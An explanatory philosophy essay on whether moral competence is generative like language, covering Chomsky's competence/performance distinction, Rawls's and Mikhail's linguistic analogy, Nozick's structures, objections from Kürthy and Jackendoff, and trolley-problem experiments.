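# Can moral competence be generative, like competence in a language?

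## What does it mean for a competence to be generative?

Moral competence is the knowledge or capacity behind a person's moral judgements and conduct. It is generative if it can yield correct results for an unlimited range of new cases from finite resources. Philosophers and psychologists have long compared moral competence with competence in a language. Someone who grows up speaking English hears a limited number of sentences but can then understand and produce sentences that nobody has said before. The same child also meets a limited number of moral cases, through example, correction and stories. The comparison raises the question of whether the child can then judge and act well in situations unlike any encountered while growing up, and if so, how.

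The comparison owes its modern form to the American linguist Noam Chomsky. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Noam Chomsky* explains that his work began from the observation that nearly all adults effortlessly produce and understand a potentially infinite number of sentences. Few readers will have seen the sentence "The dentist's llama refused to sign the lease" before, but none will have trouble understanding it. The behaviourist psychology of the 1950s treated speech as responses that training had attached to stimuli, which leaves it unclear how anyone understands a sentence they were never trained on. It is equally hard to explain, on that view, why speakers reject certain sentences. No English speaker answers "Have you any wool?" with "Yes, I have any wool", though most could not say what is wrong with it. Practically nobody says such sentences, so parents have no occasion to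 correct them. Chomsky concluded that speakers have largely unconscious knowledge, and he made that knowledge the subject of linguistics.

### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky called this knowledge competence and distinguished it from performance, the actual use of language in concrete situations. Performance depends on competence but also on other things, such as memory and attention. People abandon sentences halfway, lose the thread, and change their minds about what they meant to say, so a transcript of ordinary talk is only indirect evidence of what they know. Chomsky set these other factors aside by describing an idealised speaker-listener who knows the language perfectly and has no memory limits or lapses of attention.

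Most people can't follow the sentence "The letter that the clerk that the mayor hired lost has turned up" at first reading, yet it breaks no rule of English. It says that the mayor hired a clerk, the clerk lost a letter, and the letter has turned up, with each clause nested inside the next as in the easy phrase "the letter that the clerk lost". In Chomsky's terms the sentence is grammatical but not acceptable. It is hard because the reader must hold three unfinished subjects in memory at once. Sentences of equal length that add each clause at the end ("the mayor hired the clerk that lost the letter that has turned up") are easy. Chomsky could explain this too, because a device with a bounded memory can process any number of clauses that branch to the right, while repeated nesting exceeds its capacity.

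The distinction between competence and performance seems to apply to moral judgement too. A tired juror who loses track of which defendant knew what may, through a failure of performance, reach a verdict she would reject after a night's sleep. But if a juror is rested and attentive and still sees nothing wrong with convicting a man for his brother's crime, her competence is defective.

Not all linguists accept the division between competence and performance. Those who favour usage-based theories hold that what Chomsky calls competence is itself a product of use, and others have complained that "performance" became a wastebasket for facts that do not suit the theory. The temptation to use it that way is, if anything, greater in ethics, because a theorist can dismiss any unwelcome judgement as a slip. The explanation of the nested sentence avoids this problem because limits of memory exist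 whatever the grammar of English is, and we can use them to predict which sentences will be hard. A moral theorist who calls a judgement a performance error needs similarly independent evidence.

### A grammar small enough to count

How finite means give unlimited results is easiest to see in a toy grammar. It has two nouns, "dogs" and "cats", two verbs, "chase" and "fear", and the word "that". It has two rules:

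- A sentence is a noun phrase, then a verb, then a noun phrase.
- A noun phrase is a noun, which may stand alone or may take after it "that", a verb and a noun phrase.

If every noun stands alone, there are 2 noun phrases and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sentences, among them "dogs chase cats" and "cats fear cats". One level of embedding adds 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 phrases such as "dogs that chase cats", which makes 10 noun phrases and 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 sentences. At the next level, any of those 10 phrases can follow "that" and a verb, so there are 2 + (2 × 2 × 10) = 42 noun phrases and 42 × 2 × 42 = 3,528 sentences. In general, if one level has N noun phrases, it has 2N² sentences, and the next level has 2 + 4N noun phrases.

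| Levels of embedding allowed | Noun phrases | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 |
| Up to one | 10 | 200 |
| Up to two | 42 | 3,528 |
| Up to three | 170 | 57,800 |

There is no last row, and the growth comes entirely from the second rule, which defines a noun phrase in terms of other noun phrases. Mathematicians call such a rule recursive. Chomsky remarks that Wilhelm von Humboldt described language in the nineteenth century as making "infinite use of finite means", but that the technical tools for stating such a system precisely came only with later work on the foundations of mathematics.

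Suppose one person has learned the two rules and another has memorised all 3,528 sentences of the third row. They would give the same answers on any test that stops at two levels of embedding, but a single sentence with three levels would distinguish them. Good answers on a moral or grammatical test are evidence of a generative competence only if the cases go beyond what the person could have memorised.

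The grammar's rules also specify how the parts of a sentence group together. "Dogs that chase cats fear dogs" contains the words "cats fear dogs" in a row, but the dogs that chase cats are the ones who are afraid. One must know the grouping to understand this. Linguists call such an analysis a structural description. Its counterpart in moral psychology is the mental breakdown of an action into causes, effects, means, ends and side effects, to which moral principles might then apply.

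A system can produce infinitely many outputs and still leave a great deal out. The toy grammar yields infinitely many sentences, but none of them is about horses and none is a question.

### Two senses of "generative"

In linguistics, "generative" has a technical sense. Chomsky calls a grammar generative when it is explicit, meaning that its rules spell out exactly what structure each sentence has. A traditional school grammar gives examples and hints and relies on an intelligent reader to work out the rest, but a generative grammar has to work without that help. A grammar generates a sentence if its rules assign a structure to it. The rules don't describe the steps by which anyone produces or understands the sentence. In this sense even the toy grammar without embedding is generative, although it generates only eight sentences.

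In the looser sense, a generative competence is an ability to cope with novelty. An experienced midwife may deal well with a birth unlike any she has attended, though nobody has written down rules for doing so and there may be no such rules to write. The eight-sentence grammar, by contrast, is fully explicit but provides hardly any ability to handle new cases.

In the question of whether moral competence is generative, "generative" has the looser sense, with the requirement that the judgments be correct. It is a further hypothesis that this competence rests on a moral grammar, a system of largely unconscious principles that assigns moral verdicts to represented actions. The fact that people judge new cases doesn't establish this hypothesis without further argument.

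Correctness has to be part of the definition because even a trivial rule can produce unlimited output. The rule "everything is permitted" is finite and explicit, and it gives a verdict on every action anyone could describe, but nobody would call it moral competence. The standard of correctness is easy to find for language, since what counts as English depends on what speakers of English know, but it is much harder to find in ethics. Whole societies have approved of slavery without hesitation, and their fluency in applying that view to new cases did not make it right.

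### Rawls's comparison

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the comparison its best-known statement in ethics. In section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls assumes that people normally develop a sense of justice, which is a skill in judging things just or unjust and giving reasons, along with some desire to act accordingly. He infers that this capacity is extraordinarily complex from the "potentially infinite number and variety of judgments" that people are prepared to make. Because a list of the judgements would not describe the capacity, Rawls wants a set of principles that, together with a person's beliefs and knowledge of the circumstances, would lead that person to the same judgements.

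Rawls compares this with the linguist's attempt to describe the sense of grammaticalness, a speaker's ability to recognise well-formed sentences, and cites the opening pages of *Aspects*. The linguist tries to state principles that draw the same distinctions as a native speaker, and this has required theoretical constructions far removed from the rules people learn at school. Rawls expects the principles of a theory of justice to go similarly far beyond everyday precepts, and thinks they may eventually require "fairly sophisticated mathematics".

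The two projects also use similar data. Chomsky's grammarian relies on the intuitions of a native speaker, who is often the grammarian himself, and Rawls writes that for the purposes of his book only the views of the reader and the author count. Rawls also has his own version of the distinction between competence and performance. He sets aside judgements that people make with hesitation, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. He calls the rest considered judgements, those in which the moral capacity is most likely to appear without distortion. Because these tests exclude judgements based on the conditions in which they were made, rather than their content, they partly answer the wastebasket complaint.

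The comparison is looser than it may look in two ways. First, Rawls's principles should yield the right judgements if people apply them "conscientiously and intelligently". A generative grammar in the technical sense cannot rely on anyone's intelligence, so a theory could satisfy Rawls and still leave much of how people judge unexplained. Second, when a theory of English conflicts with what speakers firmly accept, the linguist changes the theory, but Rawls allows the person to change their judgement instead. Someone who meets an attractive account of justice may give up a judgement that does not fit it, especially if the account helps to explain how the judgement went wrong. Rawls's goal is reflective equilibrium, which a person reaches after weighing rival accounts and either changing some judgements to fit one of them or keeping the original convictions. He therefore says that the view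 of moral theory as describing our moral capacity is provisional. His critics focus on this point, doubting that an accurate description of people's judgements could show that the judgements are true.

### Operative and express principles

The legal scholar John Mikhail turned Rawls's few paragraphs into a research programme. The proposal to study moral competence with the questions and concepts that Chomsky used for language is called the linguistic analogy, and Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007) sets out a framework of this kind for describing the nature and origin of moral knowledge. Its three core questions, each modelled on one that Chomsky had asked about language, are what a person's moral knowledge consists of, how the person acquires it, and how the person uses it.

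The three questions concern different aspects of a generative competence. The first is what finite resources produce the endless judgements. The second is whether a child's limited experience could have supplied those resources. The third concerns performance, meaning how the knowledge leads to a judgement in the time available, while the person has other things on their mind. In *Reviving Rawls' linguistic analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman also ask whether some forms of brain damage disrupt moral competence but spare other reasoning, how the machinery evolved, and whether people with different moral grammars find one another as incomprehensible as native speakers of Chinese and Italian do. The analogy looks strained on that last question, because people from different moral traditions usually understand quite well what the others condemn, but disagree.

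Chomsky warned that speakers' reports about their language may be mistaken, and that a grammar should specify what a speaker knows, whatever the speaker says about it. Mikhail applies this warning to ethics. He looks for the operative principles of intuitive moral judgement, which are the principles that in fact produce a person's judgements, whether or not the person can state them. Express principles are those a person states to explain or justify a judgement. This emphasis on intuitions departed from the once-dominant research of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, which had concentrated on the reasons people gave.

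Suppose a woman condemns a colleague's lie about his expenses and explains that lying is always wrong. The same week, she tells a friend that they are going out for a quiet dinner, when thirty guests are waiting to surprise him, and she sees nothing wrong with it. Her express principle, "lying is always wrong", cannot have produced both judgements, so something else is operative, perhaps a principle about lies that the deceived person would later welcome, or one about lies told for gain. We can find out by varying the cases and seeing where her judgement changes.

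Even if a principle matches all of someone's past verdicts, it may not be the principle that produced them. Chomsky (2013), in *What Kinds of Creatures Are We?*, distinguishes the set of expressions a grammar yields from the procedure that yields them, and compares this to the difference between the theorems of an axiom system and their proofs. Two people may condemn the same lies for years, one because lies take a choice away from the hearer and the other because lies damage trust, and then disagree about a lie to a dying man that nobody will ever discover. Agreement in familiar cases is weak evidence of how a person will judge unfamiliar ones, unless it also reveals something about the principle the person is using.

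### What the ability might be, and what might be new

"Generative moral competence" could refer to several abilities, but the linguistic analogy applies most directly to only one, the ability to judge new cases. Someone with this ability can take a description of an action and say whether the action is forbidden, permitted or obligatory, which philosophers call its deontic status. Suppose that an old man whose memory is failing presses his savings on the neighbour who does his shopping. A competent judge can say whether she may accept them without having met the case before.

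Producing good new actions is a different ability. The neighbour at the door has no list of options to mark as permitted or forbidden. She has to notice that something is wrong, think of going with him to the bank or ringing his daughter, and do it without humiliating him. The toy grammar has a similar gap. Its rules determine that "dogs chase cats" is a sentence, but not whether this is the moment to say it. In 2013, Chomsky wrote that linguists had made great progress on the finite means of language, but that the infinite use of those means was still largely a mystery.

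A third ability is forming new moral concepts. Sometimes people can't judge or act well until someone has formed one, because it changes the terms in which they describe cases. A grammar that only combines existing words has no counterpart to this ability, although speakers of real languages coin words all the time.

Cases can be new in different ways. A case may be a new combination of familiar morally relevant features. For example, a man who has promised to guard a neighbour's boat and leave it at its mooring sees a stranger drowning, whom he can reach only by taking the boat out. A case may also have a new feature, a morally relevant consideration that the agent has not met before, as when a child who knows about hitting, stealing and lying first hears a secret from a friend and has to work out what she owes him. A case is conceptually new when existing moral concepts do not describe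 it adequately. Once ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had irreversibly stopped functioning, doctors had patients who were neither clearly "alive" nor clearly "dead", as people then used the words.

In terms of the toy grammar, a new combination is a sentence with one more level of embedding, which the rules already cover. A new feature is like a new word, such as "horses". Once the learner knows that it is a noun, the rules determine where it can go in a sentence, but they do not supply its meaning. Conceptual novelty is like wanting to ask a question in a language that has only statements. Strong results on new combinations, which recursion can handle, are therefore weak evidence about new features or conceptual novelty.

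The boundaries depend on the agent and on the description. The secret is a new feature for the child but a familiar one for her mother. A theorist can also redescribe almost any case as a new combination of familiar features by making the features abstract enough, for example by using only harm, benefit and consent. The difficulty is then deciding whether those features are present. Before anyone can apply "Do no harm" to the patient on the ventilator, someone has to decide whether switching off the machine can still harm him, and the principle isn't enough to settle that.

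## Does the ability to judge endless new cases prove that morality has a grammar?

The main argument for a moral grammar starts from the fact that people can judge cases they have never met. David Hume gave an early version of it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), more than two centuries before Chomsky. Hume held that people tell moral good from evil by a feeling of pleasure or pain, and he asked where these feelings come from. He thought it absurd that we could have a separate inborn instinct for each duty, because the number of our duties is "in a manner, infinite". He added that nature generally produces great variety from a few principles, and that we should expect to find some general principles behind our moral notions too.

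Hume was arguing against an inborn list of duties. Miklós Kürthy (2019), in *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, points out that the argument works equally well against a learned list, since nobody has already met every situation they can judge. But Hume's conclusion is weaker than the hypothesis of a moral grammar. A few general causes could shape all our moral feelings without our having any rules in our heads, just as the planets move according to a few principles that aren't stored inside them.

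### Why a list is not enough

Suppose that moral cases differ in only 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone gets hurt, whether that person consented, and whether the agent had made a promise. These features can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. A child who learned the verdict on ten combinations every day would need about 287 years to learn them all, and a twenty-first feature would double the time. The argument therefore doesn't require an infinite number of cases, since a million is already too many to learn one by one.

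A simple method can judge new cases without a grammar. It gives each of the 20 features a number, positive if the feature counts in favour of an action and negative if it counts against, and permits an action if its total is zero or more. This yields a verdict, though perhaps a bad one, on all 1,048,576 combinations of features, including those that nobody has considered. The method has nothing like the syntax of a language, because it doesn't group features into units or nest one unit inside another.

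### Nozick's two lists

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1968), in *Moral Complications and Moral Structures*, tried to work out what finite structure could "generate" a person's judgements about which actions are impermissible. He doubted that people deduce these judgements from principles without exceptions. A person's view of an act often changes as they learn more about it, which is hard to explain if the first view already followed from such a principle. Many people are also unwilling to state principles of this kind. Writing for a law journal, Nozick thought that lawyers would sympathise, because they know how often a statute causes injustice in a case the legislature did not foresee.

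His simplest structure consists of a list of wrong-making features, a list of right-making features, and a set of inequalities that state which combinations outweigh which. An action with features only from the first list is impermissible, and an action with features only from the second is at least permissible. With ten features on each list, these two clauses settle 2,046 of the 1,048,576 combinations. One combination has no features, and the remaining 1,046,529 have features from both lists, so each needs an inequality.

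Nozick tentatively adopts conditions that let one judgement settle many others, so a person does not have to learn all these inequalities separately. If they did, the structure would be no better than a list. One condition is that adding wrong-making features to an action cannot make it better. If breaking a promise outweighs sparing a friend a long walk, then so does each of the 511 larger sets of wrong-making features that include breaking a promise. Another condition lets a person compare right-making features. Suppose that saving a life outweighs breaking a promise, but sparing a friend a walk does not. Saving a life must then outweigh everything that sparing the walk outweighs, such as arriving late for tea, even if the person has never compared the two.

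Nozick found that an action's own features are not enough to determine whether it is permissible. In one of his examples, a man is chasing someone he means to harm or kill, and he asks you which way his victim went. You may lie if only a lie will stop him, but not if he would also listen to reason, although the lie has the same features in both cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lying has a wrongness of 3 and saving the victim a rightness of 10. If lying is the only way to save the victim, the 10 outweighs the 3. If you could achieve the same 10 by reasoning with the pursuer, without doing any wrong, lying adds 3 units of wrong and no extra good. Nozick's revised principle forbids an action if a less wrong alternative is available and the action's extra wrong outweighs its extra good. In the toy grammar, by contrast, whether "dogs chase cats" is a sentence does not depend on what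 else the speaker could have said.

### From novelty to a grammar

Mikhail draws a stronger conclusion from the same starting point. In a passage from 2011 that Kürthy quotes, he argues that we cannot explain how a person projects finite experience onto entirely new cases unless "she is guided, implicitly, by a system of principles or rules". His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People can judge an unlimited, or at least enormous, range of new cases.
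2. Their judgements of these cases are often stable and predictable, so they are not guesses.
3. Each person has met only a finite number of cases and can remember only so much.
4. The judgements therefore cannot come from a stored list of cases and verdicts.
5. The best explanation is that implicit principles carry the person's limited experience over to new cases.
6. These principles form a moral grammar.

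Step 2 is open to doubt. In the lecture notes *A Linguistic Analogy*, Butterfill objects that the order in which people read a pair of dilemmas sometimes affects how they judge them, even among professional philosophers. If people identified the structure of each case correctly and applied fixed principles to it, the order should make no difference. A defender of moral grammar could attribute order effects to performance rather than competence, if independent evidence supported that explanation. Still, the argument up to step 5 only requires judgements to be much more regular than guesses. Order effects are stronger evidence against the claim that people consistently apply a fixed set of principles than against the claim that something finite guides them.

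Kürthy accepts the argument through step 5 but objects to step 6, where moral principles are treated like principles of syntax. Marc Hauser drew this comparison especially clearly in 2006, when he wrote that the principles of the moral faculty must recombine a finite set of elements into new expressions or principles, much as a grammar recombines words.

### Where the endless variety comes from

Unlike the rules of a grammar, which produce the endless variety of sentences, moral principles do not produce the endless variety of actions that people judge. As Kürthy argues, people already have a system for representing actions, and moral principles assign one of a few verdicts to each action it represents.

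The linguist Ray Jackendoff proposed an account of this system in *Language, Consciousness, Culture* (2007). On his account, an action has a head, which is the part that achieves its goal. It may also have a preparation, which makes the head possible, and a coda, which restores things to how they were. Each part can itself be an action with parts of its own. Kürthy's example is making coffee in a flat where the coffee lives in the fridge. With a few details added, the plan looks like this:

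- Welcoming visitors
  - Preparation: making coffee
    - Preparation: taking the coffee out of the fridge
    - Head: brewing it
    - Coda: putting the rest back
  - Head: sitting down with the visitors

Taking the coffee out of the fridge could be a complete action for someone who thinks it doesn't belong there. Welcoming the visitors could itself be preparation for selling them the flat. Plans can therefore grow in both directions without limit, as noun phrases do in the toy grammar.

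One finite rule can sort all these plans. For example, a rule could forbid any plan in which a step, at any depth, uses something without its owner's permission, and permit all other plans. To apply it, a person would check the steps one at a time and remember only whether any had failed. If the coffee belongs to a flatmate who has refused to share it, the plan is forbidden, and it would still be forbidden with three hundred more steps. The rule is crude, since it forbids grabbing a stranger's rope to pull a child out of a river. But it gives a verdict on plans of every length, even though only the plans are recursive and the rule is not. A rule that distinguished harm as a means from harm as a side effect, as Mikhail's detailed model does, would have to consider how the steps fit together, but it too could take that structure from the plan.

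Kürthy's contrast needs care, because one can also use a grammar to sort, as when the toy grammar divides strings of words into sentences and non-sentences. And one could use the rule about permission to produce endless permitted plans, by running through all possible plans and keeping those that pass. The more important difference is where the structure comes from. The toy grammar's own rules make "dogs that chase cats" a unit, while the moral rule uses units that people need for any planning.

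The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom Kürthy quotes, offers some evidence that the two systems are separate. Psychopaths lack moral sensitivity, but they can recognise that one person is intentionally causing another pain. Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob argued in 2007 that a speaker can get from a sentence to the thought it expresses and back again, but nobody can work out from the verdict "wrong" which action it was about.

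### Forbidden acts and ungrammatical strings

Kürthy also objects that a negative verdict means something different in morality than in grammar. The toy grammar assigns no structure to "dogs cats chase", and that is all it means for the string to be ungrammatical. As far as anyone knows, he argues, the mind has no separate mechanism for labelling strings as grammatical or ungrammatical. But suppose a nurse gives a patient an overdose to inherit his house. To condemn her, we have to work out what she did, what she knew and what she was trying to achieve. If we could not tell whether the syringe held poison or medicine, our analysis would have failed, and we would have no verdict.

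In *The Natural Logic of Morals and of Laws* (2009), Jackendoff similarly calls Rawls's comparison between the sense of justice and the sense of grammaticalness "a bit shallow". People learn a language to communicate, and their ability to judge whether a sentence is grammatical is a side effect. Moral judgement, by contrast, is the point of moral competence, because it helps determine how people treat those they judge. Susan Dwyer, whose own theory of moral judgement is based on the linguistic analogy, also doubted in 2008 that moral and grammatical judgements play equivalent roles in their respective theories. Mikhail accepts that the parallel is imperfect, but the only difference he mentions is that recognising grammatical structures matters less in everyday life than recognising permissible conduct.

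Jackendoff nevertheless thinks that a theory of moral grammar is worth exploring, as part of a wider theory of how people understand persons, groups and the relations among them. In 2007 he gave his own version of the argument from novelty. People can take part in an unlimited number of social interactions, most of which they have never met in quite the same form, so they must have a combinatorial system for understanding them. If this is right, the argument supports such a system for social life in general, but it doesn't show that morality has one of its own.

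### Moral verdicts inside moral verdicts

Morality itself may have some recursion. In *Moral Reasoning*, an outline for a talk, the philosopher Gilbert Harman (2011) asks whether morality has recursive structure as language does, and gives the example that it is wrong to promise to do something wrong. Nozick had already listed features of this kind, including persuading or forcing someone to do something impermissible and punishing people for doing what they are required to do. In these cases, one has to judge the inner act before the outer one. If stealing is wrong, and persuading someone to do wrong is wrong, then it is wrong to persuade Ben to steal, wrong to persuade Ann to persuade Ben to steal, and so on without limit. This is much more like the toy grammar's recursive rule than the rule about using other people's property is.

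Harman also suggests that whether someone caused an outcome can depend on what they were obliged to do. If the roses die during a dry summer, we say that the gardener's neglect killed them. We don't say this of the postman, although he walked past every day and could have watered them too. If moral judgements affect how people describe an action, then description doesn't always come before moral evaluation, contrary to what Kürthy's account suggests.

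These examples weaken the claim that recursion belongs only to the system for representing actions, but they are far from establishing a moral syntax. A single clause about persuasion covers the whole Ann and Ben series, and it does not account for the underlying judgement that stealing is wrong. Mikhail has also become more cautious about this part of the analogy. In *Chomsky and Moral Philosophy* (2017), he allows that morality may not be an infinite combinatorial system in the way language is, and he distinguishes it from the cognitive systems that represent actions. As Kürthy notes, the argument for moral grammar then cannot exactly copy the argument for a grammar of language.

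### How much the argument supports

Step 4 survives these objections. A finite mind that makes regular judgements about a practically unlimited range of cases must have a finite basis for projecting from old cases to new ones. Kürthy believes this basis must consist of principles, which apply to descriptions more abstract than a full account of any one action. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because he uses "principle" very broadly. The cognitive scientist Nicolas Baumard rejects moral principles in favour of a single "mutualistic logic", by which people weigh everyone's costs and benefits for fairness. Kürthy replies that this logic is itself a principle. If so, the method of adding up 20 numbers is also a principle, and hardly anyone who accepts steps 1 to 4 could deny that people have principles. Some theorists also think people can project from remembered examples without using rules.

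It is also too easy to find a principle that fits a person's moral judgements. Nozick shows that one can take any complicated set of moral views, assign 1 to every action they permit and 0 to every action they forbid, and then say that the person is following the principle "maximise this number". This principle matches every judgement but doesn't explain why the person makes it. To support a moral grammar, a theorist has to specify its rules independently of those judgements and then show that the rules predict how people judge new cases.

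Even a genuine principle may account for only a small part of how someone judges a new case. In *Linguistics and moral theory*, Harman and Preston-Roedder (2010) make a modest case for the comparison with language, arguing that analogies at least suggest questions and shape the direction of research. Like Kürthy, they use utilitarianism as an example. A person who judged every action by whether it increased overall happiness would have one principle that covered all possible cases but did not resemble syntax. Kürthy doesn't think people judge this way, but he uses the example to show what would be difficult about judging a new case. To judge fracking, such a person would first have to know that it means fracturing rock with pressurised liquid to extract gas and oil, and then find out what it does to the environment and to people. The principle would apply only to the final estimate of happiness.

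New features pose a problem for Nozick's own lists. He thought that for any finite list of someone's moral considerations, one could describe a situation that would make the person say "Oh yes, I overlooked that one". The overlooked feature had played no part in any earlier judgement, but a full description of the person's moral views would somehow have to include it. Nozick called his lists open-ended to mark this problem, and did not settle whether they were finite or infinite. A year after finishing the essay, he added a footnote saying that complete success would have produced a "Tractatus Logico-Ethicus", and that perhaps an "Ethical Investigations" was needed. The titles allude to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who tried in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* to state the logical form that all meaningful language shares. He gave up that project in his later *Philosophical Investigations* and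 looked at the many different ways people use words.

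## How would a moral grammar reach a verdict, and does it fit what people judge?

Mikhail has worked out explicit rules for one small area of morality, cases in which saving someone may mean harming someone else. He builds on examples by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson in which a runaway trolley, or in his versions a train, is about to kill five people. In his case Bystander, a man beside the track can throw a switch and turn the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, a man on a bridge can stop the train only by throwing a heavy man in front of it. Both rescues save five people and kill one, but most people permit throwing the switch and condemn throwing the man.

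### Battery and double effect

Mikhail explains these judgements with two rules. The first, the prohibition of intentional battery, takes its name from the common law. In *Universal moral grammar*, it forbids purposely or knowingly causing harmful or offensive contact with another person without their consent, or otherwise invading their bodily integrity. Causing a train to hit someone is also battery, even if the agent never touches the victim. On its own, this rule would forbid both rescues, because the man at the switch knows that the train will hit someone.

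The principle of double effect makes exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains the basic idea, which is that people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of achieving something good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Mikhail's version has four conditions. An otherwise forbidden act with both good and bad effects may be permissible if:

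- the agent does not directly intend the forbidden act itself, such as a battery;
- the agent directly intends the good effects but not the bad ones;
- the good effects outweigh the bad ones; and
- no morally better alternative is available.

People directly intend their ends and the means they choose to reach them, but not side effects, even ones they are sure will happen. The condition about alternatives also covers Nozick's example of a man chasing his victim, where deceiving the pursuer is not permissible if he would listen to reason.

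### From a story to a verdict

Neither train story mentions battery, means or side effects. In Mikhail's model, a set of conversion rules turns the story into a structural description that includes them. This takes five stages:

1. Put the events in order of time, counting from the moment the agent acts.
2. Identify causes and effects, so that "he killed the man" becomes "he did something that caused the man's death".
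3. Mark the good and bad effects. A death is bad, and preventing a death is good.
4. Work out which events are the agent's ends, which are means and which are side effects.
5. Classify the events in legal terms. Harmful contact without consent is battery, and causing a death is homicide.

The prohibition and its exceptions then apply to the result, which Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998), in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, call an act tree. They based it on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of action. The trees that Mikhail (2017), in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, draws for the two cases contain the following parts:

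- Bystander
  - Means: throwing the switch, which turns the train
  - End: preventing the train from killing the five
  - Side effects: causing the train to hit the man (battery), which kills him (homicide)
- Footbridge
  - Means: touching the man, throwing him, and causing the train to hit him (each a battery)
  - End: preventing the train from killing the five
  - Side effect: killing the man (homicide)

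In Bystander, the five are safe as soon as the train turns, before it hits the man on the side track. They would be saved even if that track were empty, so the battery is a side effect. Five lives outweigh one, and the man at the switch has no better option, so the act meets all four conditions and is permissible. In Footbridge, the five are in danger until the train hits the man. The battery is the means of rescue, so the agent directly intends it and the act remains prohibited.

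The man's death is a side effect in Footbridge too, because the collision stops the train. If he somehow survived it, the five would still be safe. A rule against killing as a means would therefore not condemn throwing him. This is an example of what philosophers call the problem of closeness, and Mikhail avoids it here by making battery the forbidden act.

Intentions are especially hard to infer because every action has many effects. In *Presumed Innocent*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone who raises a hand to answer a question, but also creates a small breeze and hits a person who has suddenly stood up. They propose that when an action has a good and a bad effect, people presume that the agent intended the good one unless they learn otherwise. Their experiments with adults and preschool children provided the first evidence for this presumption. Mikhail's model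 depends on it, because knowing that a man threw the switch doesn't establish whether he wanted the five to live or the one to die.

The same researchers also tested the trees directly in *The Mental Representation of Human Action* (Levine, Leslie and Mikhail, 2018). They used a series of linguistic probes to find out how people represent two classic dilemmas. The answers supported the proposed trees, but some were surprising, and the researchers ran three further studies to explore them.

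### Twelve cases

Mikhail wrote twelve cases in which small changes to the story should change the verdict.

| Case | What the agent can do | Verdict in the model, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Turn the train away from five people and towards one | Permissible: battery is a side effect |
| Footbridge | Throw a man in front of the train to save five | Forbidden: battery is a means |
| Expensive Equipment | Turn the train away from costly equipment and towards a man | Forbidden: the good does not outweigh the bad |
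| Implied Consent | Throw a man clear of the train, injuring him | Permissible: he would presumably consent |
| Intentional Homicide | Turn the train, as in Bystander, in order to kill an enemy | Forbidden: the agent intends the bad effect |
| Loop Track | Turn the train onto a loop where a man's body will stop it | Forbidden: battery is a means |
| Man-in-Front | Turn the train onto a loop where a heavy object will stop it, with a man in front of the object | Permissible: battery is a side effect |
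| Costless Rescue | Turn the train onto an empty track | Obligatory: rescue harms nobody |
| Better Alternative | Turn the train towards one man when a harmless option exists | Forbidden: a better alternative is available |
| Disproportional Death | Turn the train away from one person and towards five | Forbidden: the bad outweighs the good |
| Drop Man | Throw a switch that drops a man in front of the train | Forbidden: battery is a means |
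| Collapse Bridge | Throw a switch that collapses a bridge into the train's path, with a man on it | Permissible: battery is a side effect |

Intentional Homicide differs from Bystander only in what the agent wants. In the version in an MIT OpenCourseWare questionnaire, Mark doesn't care about the five men on the main track, but he sees a chance to kill a man he hates. His motive overrides the presumption of good intentions, so his act is wrong according to the model, even though the same people would live and die as in Bystander. Costless Rescue needs a further rule about rescue, because neither the prohibition of battery nor the principle of double effect makes anything obligatory.

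*Six Trolley Problem Experiments* (Mikhail 2011) describes the original tests, which Mikhail ran with Cristina Sorrentino and Elizabeth Spelke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1995 and 1999. Their 1998 report covers three experiments with 125 men and women aged 18 to 60. Men and women largely agreed, and their judgements were consistent with the act trees. Mikhail also reports a comparison of Bystander and Footbridge (n = 40, chi-square = 29.0). If the answers were split evenly between the two cases, at least nine in ten respondents must have permitted throwing the switch, and at most one in ten throwing the man.

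### A test on the web

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, collected judgements from about 5,000 visitors to a website between September 2003 and January 2004. For the main comparisons, they used only the first case each person judged, so earlier cases could not influence the answer. They found that 89% thought it permissible for Denise, a passenger on a runaway train, to turn it away from five people and towards one. Only 11% thought it permissible for Frank to shove a man off a footbridge to stop the train.

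Frank's case differs from Denise's in more than his use of the man as a means. He also touches the man, and he creates a new threat, whereas Denise redirects an existing one. The researchers therefore added a more closely matched pair, based on Loop Track and Man-in-Front. Ned and Oscar can each turn the train onto a loop that rejoins the main track before the five people. In Ned's case, the body of a man on the loop would stop the train. In Oscar's, a heavy object would stop it, but a man is standing in front of the object. Among 2,612 people, 56% judged it permissible for Ned to throw the switch, and 72% judged it permissible for Oscar.

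The principle of double effect predicts the direction of this 16-point difference, and the two stories differed only in whether the harm was a means or a side effect. But the model classifies what Ned does as forbidden, and most people judged it permissible. Since only 44% condemned Ned, at most 44% could have held both verdicts that the model implies. The difference between Denise and Frank was 78 points, so something besides the distinction between means and side effects seems to matter a great deal in Footbridge.

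### Judging without being able to explain

The web study also asked people to justify their judgements. The researchers examined the answers of 597 people who had permitted Denise's act and condemned Frank's. They set aside 267 answers that were blank or relied on invented facts, such as that the five would hear the train coming and escape. They counted a justification as sufficient if it gave any factual difference between the cases as the reason, even a morally unimportant one. Only 30% of the remaining 330 people met this generous standard. Among those who had read moral philosophy, 41% did.

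Other people wrote that they had gone with a gut feeling. Still others defended Denise by counting lives but condemned Frank because killing is wrong, without explaining why numbers mattered in only one case. Participants in Mikhail's studies were similarly puzzled. One wrote, "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable."

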